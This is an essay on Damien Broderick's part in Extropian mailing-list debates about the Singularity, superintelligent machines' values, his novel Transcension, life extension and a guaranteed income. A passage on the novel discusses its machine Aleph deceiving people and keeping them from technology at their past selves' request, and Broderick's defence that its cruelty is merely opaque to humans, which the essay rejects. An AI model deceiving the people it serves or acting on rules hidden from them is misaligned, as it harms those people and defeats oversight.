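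Broderick compared several possible futures in his 2000 paper "Tearing Toward the Spike", and again in the closing chapter of the 2001 edition of *The Spike*, without telling the public which one to prepare for. That was sensible, because each would call for different preparations. Someone who expects the first superhuman mind to be a program has reason to worry about what its programmers tell it to do, while someone who expects an uploaded person has more reason to care about who is uploaded.

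Broderick's belief in a prediction horizon limited what he could say about superhuman machines. In his 1998 comment, he warned that perhaps none of the lessons of history would be any guide after the middle of the twenty-first century, except the "austere rules of game-theory" and the laws of physics. Game theory is a large exception, because it applies to dealings between any agents with goals, whatever they are made of. But using it requires some idea of what the agents want, and Broderick had little to say about that.

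In the published excerpt from the 2001 edition, Broderick asks what an artificial intelligence would do with its "ferocious, self-augmenting intellectual powers". He answers that the future starts to go opaque at this point, then turns to how quickly such a machine could improve itself and when it might arrive. He ends with Vinge's remark that even an internet waking up along with all mankind can be viewed as a nightmare, so he did not assume that all would be well. In the 1998 comment, though, "wonderful augmented minds" guide people as they rewrite their DNA and escape death, and he does not explain why those minds would want to help. He does not consider in either text how the builders should choose a machine's goals, or what would happen if they chose badly. Moravec, whose work Broderick knew well, had made those goals the centre of his scheme.

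### "Unless a serious mistake is made"

In the same debate, Nick Bostrom said it was unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity. If nobody could know anything about the world afterwards, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make it a good one, because they could not tell which actions would help. This is a strong objection to Broderick's horizon, and equally to Yudkowsky's wish to reach the Singularity first and leave the rest to later.

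Bostrom argued that people would either create the superintelligences or become them, and so should be able to influence their values. Such minds would have the technology to make the world conform to those values. He therefore thought that predicting the outcome meant asking what the people who built the first superintelligence were likely to value. He expected only a fairly small number of plausible answers. Each defined a "track" towards a world containing as much as possible of what its makers had valued. He also thought that superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought one could use economics to predict some of their behaviour.

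He did not expect a superintelligence to replace its makers' values with a worthier goal, a change he considered at most a habit of human psychology. He found a superintelligence whose goal was to turn the universe into park benches plausible, though he could not easily imagine why anybody would build it. He thought the machine would have its creators' values if nobody made a serious mistake. He accepted that people might know those values and still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter satisfied them best, or to imagine living in it.

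Hanson similarly saw little reason to think that the concepts needed to understand new kinds of mind could not be explained to people. Vinge had compared humans among posthumans to goldfish among humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. He added that groups of people manage large organisations all the time, even though no single person understands everything such an organisation does.

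Bostrom and Hanson together make a good case that something useful can be said. Bostrom's argument also undermines Yudkowsky's division between getting there and what happens next, because if the makers' values shape everything afterwards, deciding what would be worth having is part of building the machine. But his argument depends heavily on his exception for mistakes, and he did not say how hard he thought it was to give a machine the values its makers intend. If it is easy, the makers are the right people to study, but if it is hard, the machine will most likely end up with values that nobody chose, and knowing the makers' wishes will help little.

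People on the list did discuss the possibility of error. One suggestion was that people should think of a ruling artificial intelligence as an operating system and not as an enemy. In March 2000 a list member replied that an operating system could be an enemy too, as any user of Windows 95 knew, and agreed with Yudkowsky that the greatest danger lay at the very beginning, when bad programming might leave the machine's mind unpredictable and dangerous. James Hughes later charged that the Extropians generally dismissed such risks as easy to fix or worth taking, and Yudkowsky disputed this on the list on 6 January 2002. He had some reason to, because by then he was working for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on how to make such a machine benevolent, or "Friendly", as he called it. In 1997 he had been content to leave the aftermath to his future self, but *Creating Friendly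 AI 1.0* treats benevolence as something engineers have to design.

### *Transcension*

In *TRANSCENSION*, a post to the list on 24 April 2001, Broderick (2001) said that Tor Books had bought his novel about how a superhuman machine treats people. The story takes place after the emergence of a "seed AI", an AI that starts small and improves itself. This one is based on a brain frozen in the hope of later revival. A regime called the Joyous Relinquishment holds back much of the world's technology. Its name is a pun on Bill Joy, a computer scientist who in 2000 had called for people to relinquish some dangerous lines of research. Rory Barnes and Barbara Lamar drafted substantial parts of the book, though only Broderick's name went on the cover. The epigraphs include passages by Joy, the Unabomber and Leitl, and one from a post Yudkowsky made to the list.

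*Publishers Weekly* described the novel as *Childhood's End* meets *Clueless*, a cross between Arthur C. Clarke's story about the end of the human race and a comedy about rich teenagers in Beverly Hills. Broderick remarked in a post that he would have said *Marooned in Realtime* meets *Clueless*. Chris Hibbert quoted that post in January 2002. He was a judge for a libertarian science fiction award and wanted to know if the story was at all libertarian. List members liked the novel. Greg Burch found it a playful treatment of themes they had often discussed, and Samantha Atkins agreed.

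Yudkowsky (2002), in *BOOK*, admitted on 19 February that he was not an unbiased reviewer, because the novel quoted him and briefly plugged the Singularity Institute. He rated it at 0.67 of Greg Egan's *Permutation City* and insisted that this was a very high mark. He thanked Broderick for putting his epigraph where it "sounds wise rather than silly", and recommended lending the book to a loved one who might not want to become transhuman with you. But he had "issues with Aleph", the novel's central machine. When he first encountered it, he said "no" five times while hitting his forehead with his palm, then asked who this Aleph was, since it was "none of my work". He wrote that things got better by the end, but that the novel never adequately explained some of the earlier events.

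Three months later, on 21 May, Wei Dai quoted this review and said he had been puzzled too. He asked why Aleph kept simulating a judge's reunion with his wife, and why it let parents deceive their children and make them live without advanced technology. He reasoned that the original members of that community must have asked Aleph to remove some of their knowledge and keep them deceived. He wondered whether a machine should go on deceiving someone merely because an earlier version of that person had asked it to.

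Yudkowsky's answer survives in the lines Broderick quoted in his reply the same day. Yudkowsky repeated that Aleph was clearly none of his work, and noted that, according to the novel, it began as an uploaded human. He found its behaviour cruel in a human sort of way, and said it was plainly not following "volitional-Friendliness" rules, his term for a machine that acts on people's own wishes. Broderick called the disclaimer "a very odd remark". He wrote that Aleph was all *his* work, as readers could tell from his name on the cover. The basic idea came from "Resurrection", a story he published in 1981, "a little before Eliezer turned his mind to Friendly AI". (Yudkowsky was a toddler in 1981.) Broderick added that neither Joy nor the Unabomber had yet felt the need to deny responsibility for Aleph, and that they would have had better reason to.

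Broderick was right about where Aleph came from, but he seems to have wrongly thought Yudkowsky was claiming credit. Yudkowsky more likely meant by "none of my work" that a machine he designed would have behaved better. The novel does owe something to Yudkowsky's circle, at least in its language. Broderick used Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" in the announcement, and Yudkowsky said that at certain points in the book he could hear the mailing list he had founded for discussing the Singularity.

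Broderick's defence of Aleph's conduct is less convincing. He wrote that Aleph might only seem cruel to limited human minds. He said it no more followed rules that people would recognise than it followed the Marquess of Queensberry's, and that its own rules were opaque to humans. A novelist can reasonably stop at that explanation, but it would be disastrous as a view of real machines, because people could never count anything such a machine did as evidence against it. Wei Dai's questions were more useful. People can discuss whether children should be free to leave their parents' community, or whether a past self may bind a later one, without knowing how a superhuman mind works, and anyone designing such a mind would have to settle these questions.

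Broderick continued to publish alongside other members of the circle. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted the 1998 debate and included his essay "Trans and Post" and a chapter by Moravec. A year later Broderick and the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford edited *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection about uploaded and machine minds.

Yudkowsky came to think very differently about building such machines. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recounts looking back in late 2002 on his 1997 proposals and seeing what was wrong with them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt.

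## Life extension and a guaranteed income

Like many Extropians, Broderick wanted to live for centuries, but he doubted that markets would support people who lost their jobs to machines. He defended very long lives in his comment for Robin Hanson's 1998 debate and in a 1999 book. He had already proposed a guaranteed income in *The Spike*, and he argued for it on the list, mostly against libertarians, until at least July 2001.

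### Whether life needs death

In the 1998 comment, Broderick said he was amazed that so many people denounced the idea of living indefinitely. They asked where the sweetness of life would be without the pain of losing it. He granted that hunger makes the best sauce, but conceded little else to this argument. He asked whether freedom required a class of slaves, and whether people were happy to be healthy only because someone else might die of cancer. He called this way of thinking a "doctrine of cowed consolation", fit for prisoners with no hope of escape and no wish to try. He said that only a compliant slave would ask what people would do with their freedom, and answered that they would do whatever they wished.

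He expected some people to waste the extra time, as people already waste the time they have. Others might kill themselves rather than face a life without end, a choice he thought everyone else would have to respect. But he was more interested in what ordinary people would attempt. Someone who lives for less than a century spends a quarter of it learning the basics of being human and another quarter or more in failing health. Anyone can take up the violin in middle age, or the mathematics they missed at school, but few do, and the friends of those who do put it down to a mid-life crisis. He thought such efforts would become normal if people did not decline with age, and that following the progress of science would be one of the great pastimes.

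The claim that life needs death has better versions than the one he attacked. One is that people cannot do everything, so a decision to raise a child or spend ten years on a book matters partly because those years will not come again. With unlimited time, they could do each thing in turn and lose nothing by waiting. Another version, about the shape of a life, appears in Ian Irvine's review of Broderick's book. Broderick (2000) copied the review to the list in *as others see us*. Irvine objected that the book treated old age as a disease, when it is also a time for looking back, advising others and coming to terms with death, and that younger people may need elders who have done so. He conceded that the book gave many such objections a fair hearing.

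Broderick's examples of slaves and cancer patients do not rebut either version of the argument, because neither depends on the idea that a good thing needs its opposite. Calling a belief a consolation does not refute it either, since a comforting belief can be true. His point about the violin is much better, because a short life rules out many choices as well as giving weight to the rest. Few people would say that choices would mean more if everyone died at forty. Besides, ending ageing would not make time unlimited. Michael Lorrey (2000), in *Dr. Ian Irvine's review of Damien Broderick*, estimated that people who never aged or fell ill would still live only about 4,000 years on average, because accidents would kill them. The argument from choice is therefore a reason to be wary of true immortality, which medicine cannot supply, but it gives little guidance on whether eighty years is enough.

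Lorrey, a libertarian who counted Broderick as a friend, also told Irvine that wisdom comes from living and not from "slowly rotting away". If the suffering of old age made people wise, he argued, then so would child abuse and police torture. Irvine replied that he had never attributed wisdom to suffering alone and that the comparison was absurd. Lorrey quoted the exchange on 1 December. Irvine was right about the comparison, but a healthy person of 300 would still have plenty to look back on and advice to give. Such a person would, however, lack the experience of accepting that death is near.

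Other objections concern the effect of long lives on everyone else. On 30 May 1998, when he was "gearing up" to write his book, Broderick posted some by Leonard Hayflick, the biologist for whom the Hayflick limit on cell division is named (Broderick 1998, *Hayflick on death and immortality*). Hayflick wrote that death also removes tyrants and murderers, and that many people thought it unconscionable to extend lives on an overpopulated planet. Broderick called this "rather tendentious". That is fair for the argument about tyrants, which would also justify withholding antibiotics from everybody. The population objection is more serious. Its strength depends on how many children people have and how much they consume, and Broderick did not discuss birth rates in his 1998 comment.

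### *The Last Mortal Generation*

The comment ended with a notice of the forthcoming book, *The Last Mortal Generation* (1999), which New Holland published in Sydney at 256 pages. The title refers to the possibility that people now alive will be the last to die simply because nobody can prevent it. Lyle Burkhead (1999), in *Damien Broderick's new book*, sent the list a notice from *New Scientist* that called the book a "robust, determinedly cheerful survey of death".

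The novelist James Bradley's review in the Melbourne *Age* was cooler. He complained that science could not explain much of what people worry about, such as right and wrong, or why they respond to a Leonardo as they do. Broderick answered on the list on 18 April 1999 that he had never heard a scientist claim to explain a painting by analysing its atoms, and that he had disavowed any such ambition in his book. He also quoted a passage on evolution from the book, in which he had written that the only thing in Darwinism's favour was that it was far better than believing a creator had deliberately built "the vicious ecologies we inhabit". Given that opinion of nature, he was unlikely to accept ageing because it was natural. Irvine did not mind technology that prevented unnatural deaths, but he objected to reversing "the natural processes of old age".

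The book brought the list at least one new member. Emlyn O'Regan (1999), in *ethical problem?*, was already using the phrase "last mortal generation" when someone pointed out that it was the book's title, and then discovered transhumanism, the Extropians and the list through the book. O'Regan was in their late twenties and admitted to becoming "an immortality bore", but felt guilty when an elderly person was in earshot, and asked whether one was supposed to say "Sorry you are going to die, bummer eh". O'Regan especially wanted to hear from older members, and Broderick turned 55 that week.

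That September, the world science fiction convention in Australia held a panel on whether this was the last mortal generation. Broderick (1999) wrote in *posthuman worldcons* that he also enjoyed a party given by cryonicists, who freeze the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. List members had long been interested in cryonics. The magazine *Cryonics* (1992) reported in January of that year that the Extropians often mentioned it. By 2000 Greg Burch was urging members in their twenties and thirties to get a quote for life insurance that would pay for it. Signing up was harder for Australians. A Melbourne subscriber who wanted to sign up with his wife in 1999 found most providers were in the United States, and the following April a member called Emlyn, presumably O'Regan, asked whether anyone could get "snapfrozen" in Australia. Max More still recommends the procedure, under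 the name "biostasis", and told Giulio Prisco of Turing Church that it should be "Plan A". No evidence has turned up that Broderick made arrangements for himself.

In 2001 Broderick told an interviewer that treatments for ageing had to arrive by about 2025 to save him. They did not arrive in time. Black Gate reported that he died after a long illness on 19 April 2025, three days before his 81st birthday. He expected the Spike in around 2050, when he would have been 106, so he needed ordinary medicine to make great progress well before superhuman machines could help.

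### The argument of April 1998

In late April 1998 Paul Hughes (not the James Hughes who wrote about the movement's politics) challenged the list's free-market supporters to say how people would live once machines had taken their jobs. Clemmensen replied that unaugmented humans would soon be economically obsolete and that the best they could hope for was generous successors. Hughes objected that automation might starve people before they had access to nanotechnology. Clemmensen agreed that the transition was the problem, though he expected it to happen almost overnight. He said that if nanotechnology gave him a "universal factory box", he would make a free copy for anyone who asked.

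Broderick responded on 27 April with a passage from *The Spike* that drew on Robert Theobald, an American futurist who had predicted in the early 1960s that computers would take over routine work in offices as well as factories. Don Arthur (2016), in a paper for the Australian parliamentary library, quotes Theobald as saying in 1967 that society had to "break the present link between jobs and income". Theobald had also signed a 1964 letter to President Lyndon Johnson calling for an adequate income as a right. In *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, James Hughes (2003) recounts the sociologist Daniel Bell's reply that automation on that scale would raise both productivity and unemployment, and that so far it had affected only a couple of industries. Hughes admits that the signatories had expected the change too soon, so Broderick was reviving a forecast whose timing had already been wrong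 once.

Broderick wanted the guaranteed income to be an "inviolable constitutional entitlement". It would help people without jobs to start a small business or pay for long study, and companies could train people for longer because they would not have to pay them full wages during training. He also liked Theobald's "consentives", groups who would make things together because they wanted to, and compared them to garage bands and shareware writers. Their goods would cost little more than materials and transport. He thought minting would eventually make even these hopes out of date, but that cheap minting was at least a decade or two away.

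Broderick argued on moral grounds that the income was an inheritance. He said a company that replaced all its workers with robots was living as "a parasite on the investment of the past", because generations of people had built the economy and the technological culture that made the robots possible, and all their descendants were owed a share. A libertarian could reasonably reply that wages had settled the debt for factory work, but this is a poor answer for language, law and published science, which the robots also depend on and which no company ever bought outright. Broderick's critics attacked the practicalities of the income and did not address this argument.

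Hanson replied the next day that no entitlement was inviolable, and that a disruptive transition might also disrupt the government meant to make the payments, or the public goodwill behind them. He asked whether funding the payments would take huge taxes on the very goods that Broderick expected to be so cheap. If the purpose was to insure people against losing out, he argued, they could buy private insurance now. He added that Broderick would benefit from reading economists' work on the subject.

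In *Minimum income*, Broderick (1998) answered that he saw the payment as a dividend from the automated parts of the economy. Australia had recently sold a large part of its state telephone company, and about a third of families had bought shares, which rose at once. To Broderick this looked like theft from everyone who could not afford to buy. He suggested that a government could perhaps allot shares so that displaced workers kept receiving part of the extra output "their absence made possible". He expected some of them to sell the shares for drugs and be back the following week. He wrote of the economics, "I know, I'm shockingly ignorant." Hanson does not seem to have replied.

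Two days earlier, Tony Belding (1998), a member much friendlier to markets, had reached nearly the same conclusion. In *A Challenge To All Extropians/Free Marketeers*, he wrote that displaced workers should ideally become owners of the machines that had replaced them. He thought this might not happen by itself, because one rich bank can supply all the capital anyone wants, whereas a worker can supply only one year of labour per year, so employers who need more must hire more people. Belding had once devised a solution with little role for government, but could no longer remember how it worked.

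Shares would provide the money Hanson asked about, but the workers would still need a way to get them. A government can give away a telephone company it already owns, but it would have to buy or confiscate shares in private robot factories, or tax their owners. Hans Moravec expected people to live on taxes paid by robot companies. James Hughes reports that Moravec, in his book *Robot*, proposed slowly lowering the retirement age until pensions began at birth. Hughes also quotes an essay in which Hanson accepted that taxing uploads and compensating the losers would be better than banning uploads.

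### Insurance and charity

On 30 April, Peter McCluskey questioned Hanson's alternative. He asked whether any private company would sell such insurance and was likely to survive the upheaval well enough to pay. He also asked whether a policy could distinguish people displaced by machines from people who were not trying very hard to find work. He thought supporters of government insurance had to answer these questions too, and he suspected that half the argument was really about people without the foresight to insure themselves.

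Hanson had already proposed a scheme that avoids much of this difficulty. In *human capital market*, posted in February, Hanson (1998) suggested that people could sell part of their future wages in return for other assets. If artificial intelligence later made their work nearly worthless, they would still own the assets. Nobody would have to judge a claim, and no insurer would have to stay solvent, though the assets would have to survive. The scheme would suit the young, whom Paul Hughes had been particularly worried about, because they have the most wages left to sell. But it would do nothing for someone already out of work, and investors who expected wages to collapse would offer very little. Wei Dai had also pointed out that investors could not easily check whether people kept working hard after selling their wages.

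In *A Challenge To All Extropians*, John K. Clark (1998) preferred private charity but admitted that it might not be enough. He said he would love a guaranteed income, but no government could honestly promise one, because it could not guarantee that it would always be able to extract the money or that later politicians would always want to hand it over. He thought no government could stay in power against the wishes of its most productive class. This was an overstatement, since welfare states have taxed their most productive citizens for decades. His point would be stronger in a fully automated economy, where the owners of the machines would no longer need anyone's labour. But charity would be just as unreliable there, since it also depends on the owners' goodwill.

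No one rebutted Hanson's point about upheaval, although it applies to insurance companies and share certificates as well as constitutions. Paul Hughes reported in May that Dan Fabulich had offered one free-market answer: wages would fall, but prices would fall faster. This answer addresses only people who still have wages.

Broderick returned to the question of cost two years later, after another member multiplied $6,000 by 250 million Americans and got a bill of $1.5 trillion a year. "Don't be daft," Broderick (2000) replied. The payment would go only to people who earned less than, say, $20,000, and they would repay part of it as their earnings rose. If the $6,000 shrank evenly to nothing over that range, they would lose 30 cents of each extra dollar they earned. This is close to the negative income tax that Milton Friedman, a free-market economist, had proposed in 1962. Arthur quotes Friedman's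 demonstration that such a tax can be equivalent to a payment for everyone. Suppose everybody receives 1,000 and pays 20 per cent tax on all earnings. A person who earns y ends up with 1,000 + 0.8y. Now suppose instead that people pay 20 per cent of any earnings above 5,000, and those who earn less than 5,000 receive 20 per cent of the shortfall. A person who earns y then ends up with y − 0.2(y − 5,000), which is also 1,000 + 0.8y.

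The $1.5 trillion figure was misleading because many recipients would pay the money back in tax. Broderick's reply works while most people have jobs, but in the jobless future he was preparing for, nearly everyone would fall below the threshold, and he would need the dividend after all.

### An "anarcho-socialist" among libertarians

In September 1998 Broderick (1998), in *Fix unemployment*, challenged the "smart people on this list" to find a better solution. He conceded that an income alone would not give people a meaningful role in society, but thought that answers such as "get rid of the state" were not specific enough for most people without work. The next month, in *pension*, Broderick (1998) wrote that he favoured "some kind of anarcho-socialist polity, for want of a better term", with an unconditional minimum income for every citizen. He disclosed that five arts grants from Australian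 governments and a publicly funded doctoral scholarship had helped support him.

The most useful reply came from a libertarian at the University of Sydney, who directed him to followers of the nineteenth-century economist Henry George. They held that unclaimed natural resources belong to everybody. On this view, a government that taxes land and pollution and shares out the proceeds is compensating people for what they have lost, so it does not violate anyone's property rights. The writer was "not a convert" but thought other libertarians should take the idea seriously. The idea resembles Broderick's inheritance argument, with land in place of the work of past generations. It also gives Hanson a specific source of money, though land and pollution taxes might not raise enough.

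Erik Moeller also dissented, warning during the April debate that automation in a deregulated economy would lead to the "High Tech Middle Ages". But the libertarians were numerous enough that when Tim Maroney complained of "by-the-book fanboy libertarianism" in September 2001, Broderick answered "Too true", with a smile.

### Whether anyone would still work

The guaranteed income came up again in July 2001, when Lee Corbin complained that people were abandoning the old maxims of personal responsibility. Broderick (2001), in *'capitalist' character values*, doubted that such maxims were relevant to everyone. Brian Williams predicted that people who received the payment would become slothful, and said he did not intend to pay for it. Broderick replied that nobody would have to choose between the income and a job. The payment would be "enough to scrape by on", anyone who wanted more could earn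 it, and taxes would take it back only above a sensible threshold. It would also replace existing benefits and their red tape, which he had loathed when he was on the dole.

Corbin said that at 28 he had applied for food stamps and sat through a humiliating interview. When the office asked him to come in for another about six months later, he gave up the stamps. He thought the officials knew what they were doing, whereas with a guaranteed income "the money just rolls in". He would not do a mind-numbing job if he could get the money without it. This is one man's experience, but it suggests that some people would work less. Broderick's best answer was that there would eventually be few bearable jobs to refuse. Corbin asked why nothing of the kind had happened since the 1960s.

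Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the question would soon be irrelevant. He argued in a private email, which he forwarded to the list at Broderick's request, that society was not yet productive enough to absorb the loss of output, and that everyone might receive an equal piece of the Solar System after a Singularity in 2010. Samantha Atkins replied that people could not put off moral questions until the Singularity, just as they could not wait for heaven to resolve them.

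Russell Blackford, Broderick's friend and later co-editor, was glad to have some savings for new medicines during what he expected to be a long transition. Broderick agreed that money would be useful if the change came slowly. McCluskey then pointed out that a guaranteed income would probably not pay for uploading, and perhaps not even for cryonics. He expected sympathy for the poor to keep adding to the needs the income was supposed to cover until taxpayers refused to pay more. This was awkward for Broderick, who in 1998 had promised the benefits of long life to "the most ordinary of citizens", because an income just enough to live on would not buy the treatments if they were expensive.
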